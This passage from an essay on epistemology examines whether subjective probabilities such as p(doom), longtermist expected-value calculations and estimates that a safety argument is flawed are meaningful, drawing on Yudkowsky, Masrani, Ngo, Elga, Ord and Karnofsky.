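To see the conflict, suppose a machine picks one of those million statements at random and destroys the world if it is false. Yudkowsky expects more than one to be false, so he should prefer the lottery machine. Now suppose the lottery machine first draws a number from one to a million, then runs its lottery whatever the number is. Someone offers to change it so that when it draws a 1, it skips the lottery and destroys the world only if statement 1 is false. He should accept, because he would rather risk the world on any one statement than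 on the lottery. He should accept the same change for every other number. After all million changes, the machine picks a statement at random and destroys the world if it is false, just like the machine he rejected.

Yudkowsky leaves the contradiction unresolved. He compares forcing the two attitudes to agree to scribbling on two conflicting maps until they match. His choice is reasonable, since the arithmetic shows that at least one attitude is wrong but not which one. He discovered the error by trying to put a number on a belief that hadn't come from any numerical procedure.

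His rule is a convincing warning against treating the product of two such guesses as a final answer. It is a much weaker argument against writing guesses down to check whether they are consistent, and he lists spotting inconsistencies among the benefits of doing that. He also makes up a number himself, a 75% chance that the speakers would have given the same figures regardless of the evidence. He may have been joking, but the number is informative because his tone suggests he was more than 75% sure.

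### The critical rationalists

Vaden Masrani, a machine learning researcher, and Ben Chugg, who studies statistics, disagree more fundamentally with the practice. They host the podcast *Increments* and are critical rationalists, followers of the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch. They think that people gain knowledge by proposing explanations and looking for flaws in them, and that how strongly anyone believes an explanation has no bearing on whether it is a good one.

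In 2020 both men attacked *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a paper by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. It argues that when people compare actions, they can often ignore the effects of the first hundred or even thousand years, because so many more lives lie beyond them. The paper imagines a donor named Shivani with $10,000 to give. The Against Malaria Foundation saves a life for about $3,500, so her money would save about three people. The paper then supposes that $1 billion of grants could cut the probability of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, and that a quadrillion people are still to come. Shivani's share of the billion is one part in 100,000, so her gift would save

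10¹⁵ × 0.00001 × 0.00001 = 100,000 lives.

Masrani's *Against Longtermism* (2020) replies that "all probabilities are not created equal". The calculation treats both figures as lives saved per $10,000, even though the malaria figure came from careful measurement and the AI figure was made up. If the supposed effect of the grants were a hundred times smaller, the AI donation would still save 1,000 lives and easily beat malaria nets. For a third option, preventing a repressive world government, the assumptions behind the calculation give 100 lives. Masrani points out that assuming ten trillion future people would reduce this to one life, and Shivani could then keep her money in malaria. Without data to constrain the inputs, people can get almost any answer they like. Chugg's *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress* (2020) complains that effective altruists have given in to "mathematical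 authority".

Masrani also thinks numbers take the place of arguments. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, part of an exchange of letters with a critic named Mauricio, he quotes a passage from Ord's book *The Precipice*. Ord starts from the expert community's view that AI agents have about a one in two chance of outperforming humans in almost every task within a century. Masrani imagines replying that he is an expert too and that the chance is 0.00001%. Someone in the audience then shouts that the chance is over a thousand times greater than one half, which is impossible for a probability. Nobody learns anything from these numbers because they are given without reasons.

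Masrani would rather make decisions by inventing options and criticizing them. When a friend was wondering whether to quit his job, Masrani asked why he wanted to leave and whether he could go part-time or take a leave of absence. An expected value calculation would have compared only quitting and staying. The notes to *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, a 2024 episode of *Increments*, quote the forecaster Michael Story making a similar point about governments. He says officials facing a new disease need to know how the virus is likely to spread and what could stop it, not just a probability for future case numbers.

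This is good advice, but people can follow it and still use probabilities. Once the friend has thought of going part-time, he has to judge whether his boss will agree. Masrani discusses Alexander's example of a president who hears that an alien craft is about to land and rejects the idea of putting banana plantations on alert. Masrani says the president is criticizing the idea because the alert wouldn't accomplish anything, but that criticism requires judging how likely the alert is to help.

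The complaint about mixing guesses with measurements is stronger, although Chugg accepts that they differ only in degree. Even a published experiment takes some judgment to interpret. For example, a reader who knows that journals prefer striking results may doubt a surprising finding that passes the usual statistical test. In *A case against strong longtermism*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Masrani proposed comparing subjective probabilities only with each other. That would prevent Shivani from ranking the AI figure above the malaria figure, but she still has to give her money to someone, and the rule doesn't help her choose. She would do better to follow Chugg's suggestion and be more skeptical of figures that involve more guesswork.

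Chugg also argued that if one person thinks AI safety work will reduce extinction risk by 5% and another says 10⁻¹⁹%, nothing can settle who is right. Linch, a forum member, replied that we can check how accurate each person's other forecasts have been. Linch granted that such a record means little for tiny probabilities, possibly for anything below one in a thousand, but argued that someone whose one-in-ten forecasts are unreliable shouldn't be trusted with one in ten billion. Chugg answered that arguments should be judged on their merits, regardless of their authors' past success.

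Masrani adds that a track record describes the forecaster, not the future. Of the 37 predictions that Alexander made at 80% for 2019, 31 came true. Masrani says we would have learned the same about Alexander by testing him on questions from a pub quiz book. He is right that the record describes Alexander, but someone deciding whether to rely on Alexander's next 80% prediction needs that information, as long as the next question resembles the earlier ones. Questions about human extinction don't resemble them, so the critics have a point about forecasts of extinction.

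Masrani has two arguments that would rule out such numbers in principle. The first, in *Probabilities Without Measurements*, builds on Popper, who argued that nobody can predict the course of history because it depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow. Masrani extends this argument to probabilities, including Ord's 10% estimate for an existential catastrophe from AI that does not share human goals. He makes exceptions for conditional predictions and for events that don't depend on what people learn, such as the return of Halley's comet.

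Popper's argument shows that nobody can describe a discovery in detail before someone makes it. But people may still be able to estimate how likely a discovery is, or what will happen in a world where people keep making them. Wars and elections also depend on ideas that nobody has had yet, but most of Tetlock's forecasters beat chance in the tournaments that Mauricio cites in the letters.

The second argument is mathematical. Masrani imagines an endless row of balls that alternate between black and white, so half seem to be black. If someone rearranges the same balls so that two black ones come before each white one, two-thirds seem to be black. The share depends on the order. He thinks the same is true of the infinite set of possible futures, so probabilities over it have no meaning.

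Max Daniel, another forum member, objected that this would also forbid a probability for the number of guests at his Christmas party the next day. The party could go in infinitely many ways, since somebody could shout any number, but he only needs to think about how many people will come. In *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)*, Masrani (2021) replies that probability is a tool, and that people may use it for parties and dice because it is useful there, provided they can defend their assumptions with data or a physical theory. This position is sensible, but it makes the infinite set of futures much less important. The dispute is now about whether anyone has good enough grounds for a particular number.

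Chugg and Masrani also object that Alexander uses "50%" both when two outcomes are known to be equally likely and when nothing is known about them. Alexander compares this to the word "no". Dozens of studies support answering "no" to whether vaccines cause autism, while the same answer about drinking monkey blood rests only on nobody ever having suggested that it does. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence is behind a "no" can ask, but that helps less when someone finds the 50% in another person's calculation.

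In *Is P(Doom) Meaningful*, Liron Shapira, the host of *Doom Debates*, asked the two critics for their p(doom). Chugg said his number would vary wildly from day to day and that he wouldn't defend it or bet on it. He accepted probabilities for asteroid impacts because astronomers have counts and physical models. Shapira then asked Masrani whether the chance of humanity going extinct or being "reduced to cavemen" within a century was above one in a million, and Masrani replied that numbers are meaningless.

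Shapira tried again without numbers and asked whether humanity was crossing a solid bridge or a rickety one. Masrani said it was solid, but agreed that he wouldn't have said so at the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis. So he can rank risks, and we could turn a ranking into a number by asking whether a collapse is likelier than drawing the only white ball from an urn of a hundred, then changing the number of balls and asking again. Masrani would refuse to answer, because he thinks numbers lead people to compare things they shouldn't. His refusal is reasonable for fine distinctions, where he can't tell which is likelier. It is harder to defend for coarse ones, since anyone who calls a bridge solid presumably thinks it is less likely to collapse than a coin is to land heads.

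### Probabilities of vague claims

Someone who gives doom a probability of 15% should be able to say what would count as doom. The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks this is impossible for many claims. In *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024), he argues that such claims are true in some senses and false in others. He borrows an example in which someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told that there is, in the cells of the eggplant.

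In the discussion below the post, Ngo imagines a friend who says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years. Would it count as extinction if our descendants had engineered themselves into a different species, uploaded their minds to computers, or been frozen to be revived later? If the friend has never considered these possibilities, there may be no fact about whether the claim covered them.

The same problem affects p(doom). Here is an invented forecast for this century:

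| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | 5% |
| AI takes control, but most people live | 10% |
| A small group uses AI to rule everyone else permanently | 10% |
| None of these | 75% |

The same person's p(doom) could be 5% if only extinction counts, 15% if losing control to AI counts too, and 25% if a permanent dictatorship also counts. Two people who agree on the probability of each outcome could therefore give numbers that differ by a factor of five, because they define doom differently. People who both say 15% could also disagree about the probability of every outcome.

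John Wentworth, another commenter, would treat the meaning of "doom" as another uncertainty. Suppose a listener gives a 50% chance to the narrowest meaning, 30% to the middle one and 20% to the broadest. Under the forecast in the table, the listener's probability of doom is 0.5 × 5% + 0.3 × 15% + 0.2 × 25% = 12%. Wentworth accepts that some uncertainty about the meaning might remain even if the listener knew every physical fact. He compares this to a standard statistical model of a gas, in which the temperature stays slightly uncertain even to someone who knows the velocity of every particle.

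The 12% obeys the rules of probability, but it is unclear what it predicts. If AI took control and most people lived, nobody could say whether to score the forecast against a 1 or a 0. Vagueness also doesn't behave like ordinary uncertainty. Ngo points out that "the Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, and that every point on a sphere is the same distance from its center. Someone who expressed "mostly true" as a credence of 85% would have to be at least 85% confident that every point on the Earth's surface is the same distance from its center, which is false because the Earth has mountains.

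Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is similarly vague. Ord's description of AI that can outperform humans in "almost every task" doesn't settle whether a system qualifies if it can do all office work but can't fix a leaking pipe. A forecaster might give a 70% chance to a system that can do the office work and 30% to one that can also do the plumbing, then report 50% for AGI because it lies between them.

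The usual remedy is to settle on a definition. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky holds that a statement's meaning is mostly the specific, falsifiable predictions it points to. A forecaster could replace "AGI by 2040" with "one system will pass these five tests by the end of 2040". Anyone could then score the forecast, but it would answer a different question. A system might pass all five tests and have little effect on the world, or fail one and transform the economy. Readers who wanted to know about AGI would still have to judge how well the tests capture what they care about. They could at least see that judgment and argue with it, which they can't do when the forecast is only a 50% chance of "AGI".

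The vagueness matters more when the number changes a lot between reasonable definitions. Someone deciding whether AI deserves any attention at all may reach the same answer at 5% as at 25%. But a difference of that size could be the whole disagreement between two experts, and they would do better to give a probability for each row of the table and drop the word "doom". Some claims are already fairly sharp. Hubinger's "over 10%" was for AI killing all humans within a decade, which leaves few borderline cases except over whether AI was the cause.

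Ngo's other objection applies even to precise claims. He thinks most knowledge consists of models of how things work, and that Bayesian reasoning gives almost no guidance on building them. Bayesians measure evidence in bits, and one bit rules out half of the possibilities. If everyone with a PhD in fundamental physics had contributed a single bit toward uniting quantum theory with general relativity, he argues, physicists would have succeeded long ago. They haven't, because the hard part is inventing a theory good enough to test.

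Wentworth agrees that people should think in terms of large models, but says Bayesian methods can handle those too and that fuzzy notions of truth don't help. Ngo himself finds Bayesian reasoning useful for bets, prediction markets, and other cases where people have already worked out all the relevant possibilities and only need to choose between them.

Ngo thinks nobody has a sophisticated model of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, so nobody should be very confident about it, whether they dismiss the danger or are sure of it. By that standard, Masrani is far too confident. When Shapira asked for his p(doom), Masrani declined to give a number but said he would put the idea in the same category as the Rapture and the Mayan apocalypse.

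## Whether one number hides how little is known

Before comparing "50%" to the word "no", Alexander describes three coins. The first is fair. The second is biased, but he doesn't know which side it favors. The third may instead be a die, a roulette wheel or a US presidential election, whose outcomes somebody has sorted into "heads" and "tails" without telling him which is which. Alexander gives heads a 50% chance in all three cases, although he knows a great deal about the first and almost nothing about the third. In his view, a probability describes only the balance between outcomes.

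He is right about a single bet, since someone who must bet at even odds on the next toss has no reason to prefer heads or tails with any of the coins. But the credences should start to differ as soon as somebody starts tossing the coins.

### Five heads in a row

Suppose a coin lands heads five times in a row. If it is certainly fair, the chance of heads on the sixth toss is still 50%. If it might be biased, the five heads are evidence about the bias, and how much they should change someone's mind depends on what they believed beforehand.

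Take a coin whose rate of heads could be anything from 0 to 100%, with every rate equally likely at the start. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. A coin with a rate of θ lands heads five times in a row with probability θ⁵, so after five heads each possible rate gets a weight in proportion to θ⁵. The chance of a sixth head is the weighted average of the rates, with both integrals running from 0 to 1:

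P(sixth head) = ∫θ⁶ dθ / ∫θ⁵ dθ = (1/7) / (1/6) = 6/7 ≈ 86%

The table also includes two coins between these extremes. The person began with the same uniform prior for the one with 100 recorded tosses.

| What the person knows at the start | Chance of heads at the start | Chance after five heads |
|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 50% | 50% |
| It landed heads on 50 of its last 100 tosses | 50% | 52% |
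| It favors one side 70% of the time, but nobody knows which | 50% | 69% |
| Its rate of heads could be anything | 50% | 86% |

The difference matters for betting even before the first toss. Suppose a person has to bet $100 at even odds, may choose the side, and can pay to watch five tosses first. Watching a fair coin wouldn't improve their odds. With the coin in the last row, watching would let them pick the winning side five times in seven on average, for an expected gain of about $43. Someone told only "50%" could place the bet now but couldn't judge whether to pay to watch first.

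### Saying how far a credence would move

A credence is resilient if more evidence would probably not move it much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes resilience as a way for defenders of single numbers to represent how much evidence each number is based on. Karnofsky's "robustness" is a closely related idea.

Gregory Lewis, who has written about forecasting for effective altruists, wants people to state an estimate's resilience, meaning how much they expect further research to change it. Someone might put the chance that the UN declares a famine in South Sudan this year at 12%, and add that another five hours of research would probably move the figure by about six points. Lewis prefers this to "roughly 10%", because a listener can't tell whether "roughly" could mean 30%. Rounding also distorts calculations that use the estimate, since going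 from 12% to 10% lowers the estimated benefit of preventing the famine by a sixth.

The six points have to be possible in both directions. If the speaker expected research to push the figure up on balance, they should raise it now. By the same rule, if the speaker says "1%, but it could turn out to be 20%", the figures they might end up with have to average 1%, so the chance of ending up at 20% can't be more than one in twenty.

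The physicist E. T. Jaynes represented the same information as a distribution over probabilities, a curve showing how much weight a person gives to each possible value. The curve is a spike at 50% for a fair coin and a flat line for a coin that could have any bias, but the average is 50% for both. A reader of Alexander's 2013 essay used this idea to defend ordinary speech. People tend to give a number when their curve is narrow and to say something like "rather unlikely" when it is broad, and the reader wanted to keep this convention because listeners already understand it.

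Alexander is impatient with such "meta-probabilities", which he considers ill-defined outside a few toy situations. For a coin, the curve describes a physical quantity, the rate at which it lands heads. It is less clear what the curve would describe for a Mars landing. Lewis's version avoids this problem because it describes only how the speaker's own credence would change, but the speaker has to say what would change it. For example, a p(doom) of 10% might barely change after an afternoon's reading but change a great deal after ten more years of AI development.

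A credence can also be resilient when people know very little. In *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) mentions the question of whether the number of people born in 1984 was even. Nobody has much evidence about this, yet a credence of 50% is clearly right, and only an exact count would shift it. So a speaker who says "10%, and I don't expect to change my mind" may have studied the question thoroughly or may expect no useful evidence to turn up.

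### Giving a range instead of a number

Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, imagines a friend who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847. Most people would find this silly, and Clifton concludes that they already accept some imprecision and should argue only about how much. One commenter replied that 0.5 and 0.50496847 are both single points, and that the longer one sounds silly because so many digits suggest a resilience that nobody's estimate has. Another said that an ideal reasoner would have exact credences, which people should try to approximate. These replies explain the reaction to the friend as well as Clifton does, so the example doesn't settle whether a belief should be a range.

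Elga describes a harder case. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? Any exact answer seems arbitrary, and thinking faster wouldn't help, because the evidence doesn't favor 54% over 18%. James Joyce, Mark Kaplan and several other philosophers conclude that the right response to such evidence is an imprecise credence, a set of probabilities such as everything from 10% to 80%. Kaplan calls the demand for a single figure "the sin of false precision".

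From the start, Joyce's view gives the fair coin a credence of exactly 50% and a coin of unknown bias the whole range from 0 to 100%. Ranges can make sense of choices that single probabilities can't. In a problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If each color has a single probability, the first preference implies that red is more likely than blue, and the second implies the reverse. Someone whose credence in blue runs from 0 to two-thirds can consistently have both preferences, because each time they are choosing the bet whose chances they know.

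But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports the suggestion that people may make these choices because they worry that whoever is offering the bets filled the urn to gain an advantage. Someone could have that worry and still hold an exact credence.

Whether a range of probabilities settles a decision depends on what acting costs. Suppose experts put the chance of a serious flood in the next thirty years at between 1% and 20%, and a barrier would prevent $100 million of damage if the flood came. The barrier's expected benefit is then between $1 million and $20 million. The town should build it for $500,000 and shouldn't build it for $25 million, whichever probability in the range it uses. At $10 million, the answer depends on the probability. Maximality, the usual rule for imprecise credences, ranks one option above another only if the first has the higher expected value on every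 probability in the set, so it ranks neither building nor not building above the other at that price.

The middle of the experts' range, 1% to 20%, depends on how the town calculates it. The midpoint is 10.5%, which narrowly favors building at $10 million. But people often compare small risks by their ratios, and the middle on that scale is about 4.5%, which counts firmly against building. The range gives the town no reason to prefer either method.

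DiGiovanni argues in *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025) that nobody has to resolve such cases with a best guess. His main example is whether a pause in AI development would make an existential catastrophe less likely. A pause could give researchers and governments time to prepare. It could also come too early for research done during it to apply to the dangerous systems, or hold back careful developers while reckless ones carry on. After weighing these possibilities, a person may be unable to say which result is more likely, yet also not believe that the two are equally likely.

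These attitudes should respond differently to a small piece of evidence. If the two results really seemed equally likely, any such evidence should tip the balance. Nearly 34,000 people had signed an open letter calling for a pause, and DiGiovanni asks what should happen if the number rose to 40,000. The new signatures would be some evidence in favor, but he doubts that they should settle the matter for someone who previously had no idea.

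People still have to choose, and a critic might say that their choice reveals a credence. DiGiovanni replies that they can choose for other reasons. For example, the town might build the $10 million barrier because it once promised to protect the people in its lowest streets. He also doesn't think people should average the probabilities in the set. Someone who can't decide how to weigh the arguments usually can't decide how to weigh the probabilities either, and a precise average would hide that. He grants that the ends of a range are somewhat arbitrary too, but thinks a range is less arbitrary than a single number.

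The drawback of this freedom is that maximality can permit almost anything. DiGiovanni cites the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, who compares donating to malaria prevention with donating to the Make-a-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. Malaria nets may increase population growth, which affects natural resources, wild animals, technology and perhaps the risk of extinction. If a donor counts every effect into the distant future, the nets are better under some reasonable probabilities and the wishes are better under others. DiGiovanni attributes this to trying to count every effect. Maximality does settle what to do for everyday goals, since using the sidewalk is safer than wandering blindly into the road under any reasonable probabilities.

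### The cost of refusing good bets

Elga thinks that even in the toothpaste case, a perfectly rational person would have an exact credence. He imagines someone who cares only about money and is told in advance that they will be offered two bets on rain, one right after the other.

| | If it rains | If it doesn't rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |

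This person should take at least one of the bets, because refusing both gives up a certain $5. Bet A has a positive expected value if the chance of rain is below 60%, and Bet B does if it is above 40%, so anyone with an exact credence will take at least one. But a person whose credence runs from 10% to 80% may refuse Bet A because rain could be 80% likely, and then refuse Bet B because it could be 10% likely.

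Elga rejects the obvious fixes. Using the midpoint, 45%, would commit the person to paying at most $45 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains, which is the exactness they wanted to avoid. Becoming more confident of rain after refusing Bet A would mean changing their mind about the weather without learning anything about it. Elga also objects to refusing Bet A with a plan to accept Bet B. Once Bet A is refused, Bet B offers the same money at the same odds as if Bet A had never existed, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to keep to the plan.

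His objection to planning is less convincing than the others. The person can see beforehand that taking both bets beats refusing both, whatever the weather, and that seems a good enough reason to make a plan and keep it. Some decision theorists defend keeping such a plan, and DiGiovanni also holds that people with imprecise beliefs can avoid such losses without acting against their preferences. In the November 2024 post *Winning isn't enough*, DiGiovanni argued that avoiding sure losses only weakly limits what a person may believe.

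Elga's argument also gives little support to anyone defending a particular guess. He allows that two people with the same evidence might both be rational while holding different exact credences. If his argument is right, a perfectly rational person has some exact probability for toothpaste, but people who are not perfectly rational still can't tell whether to say 40% or 50%.

One practical drawback of ranges is that a very wide one can prevent a forecaster from learning, as Rinard points out in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*. If the range for a coin of unknown bias covers every possible opinion, it includes the opinion of someone as sure of tails as if they had seen a million tails. Five heads would hardly change that opinion, so the range would stay as wide as before, even though anyone watching should become more confident of heads.

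It is also hard to reward people for reporting their real range. The Brier score gives forecasters a reason to state their real credence, but Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, extend a proof that no scoring rule can do quite the same for imprecise probabilities. Anyone who wants to hold forecasters accountable therefore has a good reason to ask for a single number as well, even if the range describes what the forecaster believes more accurately.

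### The chance that the argument is wrong

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a talk by the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider. He spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole from the collider would cause a disaster. No one could arrive at a figure that small by introspection. It comes from physics, but it leaves out the chance that the physics or the calculation is wrong.

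Ord and his colleagues Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg show how to put that chance back. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. A report can give only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The probability that people want is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only 1 in 1,000. Then

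P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Replacing the report's figure with Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰ would barely change the total. Better physics can make the estimate that assumes a sound argument arbitrarily small, but the risk from a flawed argument will remain until people find better reasons to trust it.

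Alexander made the same point without the formula in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, a LessWrong post from 2010. He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. He would be much less confident than that, because political scientists get confused, programmers make mistakes and website staff swap two candidates' numbers, all more than one time in a billion.

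A mistake in the model could also mean that the incumbent's chances are even better than its figure. But Alexander points out that if the model is worthless, people should go back to what they would have believed without it, which in his example is 50%. So doubts about an extreme figure usually move the estimate toward the middle. A lottery with a billion players is an exception. Even if Bob has misunderstood the rules, he has no more reason to think the mistake favors him than anyone else, so his chance of winning stays at one in a billion.

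The most extreme error in Alexander's post comes from an online discussion of creationism. Someone calculated that the proteins in a living cell would come together by chance with a probability of one in 10⁴'⁴⁷⁸'²⁹⁶, and took the inverse as the odds that God made the cell. Alexander accepts that the arithmetic may be correct. But the person treated the chance of one particular random process as the chance that life began without God, which left no room for the possibility that the calculation didn't apply.

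### Where the other two guesses come from

The formula replaces one calculated number with a sum that includes two guesses. There is some evidence for P(not A), the chance that the argument is flawed. Ord and his colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers that estimated how many papers journals would retract if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The estimate was 1 to 10 in 1,000, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill someone, about 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error.

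Ord and his colleagues also examine a safety argument for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in New York. It took about thirty steps to conclude that the risk from strangelets was less than two in a billion per year. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. A related argument did have a gap. It relied on the fact that the Earth and the stars had survived natural collisions, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed and corrected the gap.

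Their corrected estimate was still below one in a trillion per year. So a safety argument can have an important flaw without the machine being dangerous, and an error rate for arguments provides no estimate of P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. That chance has to be guessed, and the guess strongly affects the result. The table keeps the report's one in a billion and the 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and changes only that guess.

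| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and his colleagues worked backward from a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, which they treated as acceptable purely for illustration. With 6.5 billion lives at stake and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed, P(X | not A), the probability of disaster given a flawed argument, would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume a value that low without a substantive argument, because few people would claim to know the right value. But the same ignorance is a reason to distrust any value above 0.15%. Alexander's advice to return to what people would have believed without the argument is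 sensible here, but it requires a guess about what a collider might do, and Yudkowsky thought nobody could make that guess.

The formula is more useful for deciding what to do next. If most of the risk comes from a possible flaw in an argument, people should look for a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. The analysis that Mangano co-wrote takes roughly this approach. Its first argument is that black holes from the collider would evaporate. If they didn't, they should be unable to lose their electric charge, and natural collisions would already have shown that charged black holes are harmless. If that argument failed too, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The arguments aren't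 fully independent, since one mistake about gravity could undermine more than one of them, but together they are much stronger than any one alone.

Another objection is that the formula applies to the paper that proposed it, which Ord and his colleagues accept. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take safety reports at face value. The report's one in a billion then becomes 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in 10 million, which is still a hundred times as high.

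A critic who applied the same 90% doubt to that result would be counting the doubt twice. Doing so would give about one in 90 million, and a few more rounds would bring the answer back near one in a billion. If the 90% already covered every reason to distrust the method, there is no more doubt to apply. The regress is harmless as long as people estimate their total doubt once, and it is a much smaller problem than the guess about what happens if the argument fails.

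This matters most when the reported probability is tiny. With the same two guesses of 1 in 1,000, a reported risk of 10% falls only to 9.99%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, notes that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. It argues that decision-makers have to work with rough expert judgments whenever doing nothing is an option, as the *Challenger* engineers did without large statistical trials.

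But an argument about machines that nobody has built is much more likely to be wrong than a well-checked physics paper. Suppose someone thinks the argument for a 10% risk has an even chance of being wrong. If they would put the risk at 1% without that argument, their estimate should be 5.5%. If they would put it at 20%, their estimate should be 15%. These adjustments are correct only if the 10% doesn't already allow for mistakes in the argument. A person's p(doom) may cover everything they are unsure about, and a listener who adjusts it again would count the same doubt twice.

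## Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Someone who adjusts an estimate for every doubt they have still ends up with one number, and a large enough number can settle a decision by itself. In a 2014 GiveWell blog post, *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, Karnofsky explained why he thinks it often shouldn't and described two ways of reaching a decision. Sequence thinking means breaking the decision into questions, making a best guess on each, and accepting whatever the guesses imply together. Cluster thinking means looking at the decision from several perspectives, noting which option each one favors, and weighing them, with a limit on how much any uncertain perspective can count.

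### Two charities

Karnofsky imagines a donor choosing between two charities. One vaccinates children against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea. The other does basic research to improve the odds that humans eventually colonize space.

A sequence thinker estimates the lives saved per dollar for each charity. For vaccination, she divides the reduction in a child's risk of death by the cost of vaccinating the child. She halves the result in case the evidence is overstated, and halves it again because the organization may be less competent than it looks. For space colonization, she guesses how much the research improves the odds and how many lives success would be worth, then divides by the budget. She cuts that result by 95% because it is so speculative, by 75% for doubts about competence, by 80% because experts seem to prefer vaccination, and by another 95% because charities like the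 vaccination one have a better track record.

These cuts divide the vaccination estimate by 4 and the space estimate by 8,000. In Karnofsky's story the space charity still has the higher estimate, so its original estimate must have been more than 2,000 times the vaccination charity's.

A cluster thinker makes the same calculations and has the same doubts. The vaccination estimate is favorable and probably not badly wrong, so it counts strongly for vaccination. The space estimate is even more favorable, but she doesn't trust it, so it counts only a little for the space charity. Organizational strength, expert opinion and track record all favor vaccination, and she is fairly confident about all three, so she gives to vaccination.

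Both donors calculate expected values from the same information. The sequence thinker treats a doubt as another number to multiply by, which a big enough payoff can outweigh, while the cluster thinker uses it to limit how much the whole calculation can matter. If an uncertain argument makes animal welfare look 100,000 times as promising as fighting poverty, Karnofsky gives it no more weight than if the figure were ten. He admits that this can look strange, since "this charity seems better run" may count as much as "that charity's goal is 200 billion times as important". When a calculation is very reliable, as in much of engineering, the two styles lead to the same decision.

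### Why limit an uncertain calculation

A single mistake can ruin a long chain of reasoning. Karnofsky's example is the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Hanson lists ten conditions that must all hold and gives each a probability between 50% and 80%. If each were 80%, the chance of success would be about 11%. If one were really 1 in 100,000, the chance would fall to about 1 in 750,000. Overlooking an eleventh condition that unlikely would do similar damage. Karnofsky expects such mistakes to make unusual plans look too good more often than too bad, so he thinks people who correct for them should usually move back toward ordinary behavior.

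He also points to how good forecasters work. The statistician Nate Silver gets worried whenever his forecast differs radically from those of his competitors, and forecasting systems usually combine several models. If one model's forecast differed from the rest by a factor of ten billion, the programmers would look for a bug.

This is good evidence about forecasting, but it may not apply to charity. A probability can be wrong by at most 100 percentage points, so a forecaster who ignores an outlier can lose only a limited amount, whereas one charity can be better than another by any amount. Robert Wiblin, commenting on the post, suspected that cluster thinking improves the typical result but could lower the average, because its failures will be concentrated where the stakes are highest. Karnofsky disagreed because he thought several of his examples showed sequence thinking leading to plainly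 irrational decisions, which is worse than being wrong most of the time.

One of those examples is a drunk person who has reasoned his way to jumping from a height. He could cut the expected benefit by 90% to allow for being drunk, but he would be drunk when he chose that figure. He is safer if no argument he thinks of that night can outweigh the fact that jumping is strange and drastic. Karnofsky thinks nearly everyone needs some of this caution even when sober, because people easily overrate their own rationality.

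He has a similar worry about people who justify an obvious harm by a distant benefit, as violent fanatics have done. He thinks that the worse the harm, the more solid the case for the benefit should be, no matter how large the claimed benefit is. He grants that cluster thinking is an incomplete defense, since a committed Marxist may be quite sure that the case for Marxism is solid.

The last of these arguments concerns effects that nobody has thought of. A sequence thinker can only count the outcomes on her list, but Karnofsky expects most of the good from a donation to come from outcomes that aren't on it. He treats expert opinion as evidence of what arguments he hasn't heard would support. He also thinks that following common-sense morality tends to have unexpected good results, though he offers no data for this. His comparison with an amateur stock trader is more persuasive. However strong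 the amateur's case for a stock looks, professionals have probably noticed something he missed.

### What sequence thinking does better

Karnofsky nevertheless says that the world needs an increase in sequence thinking more than an increase in cluster thinking. He thinks effective altruists defer too little to what seems normal, while most other people defer far too much. He would use cluster thinking to choose between options and sequence thinking to discover and understand them.

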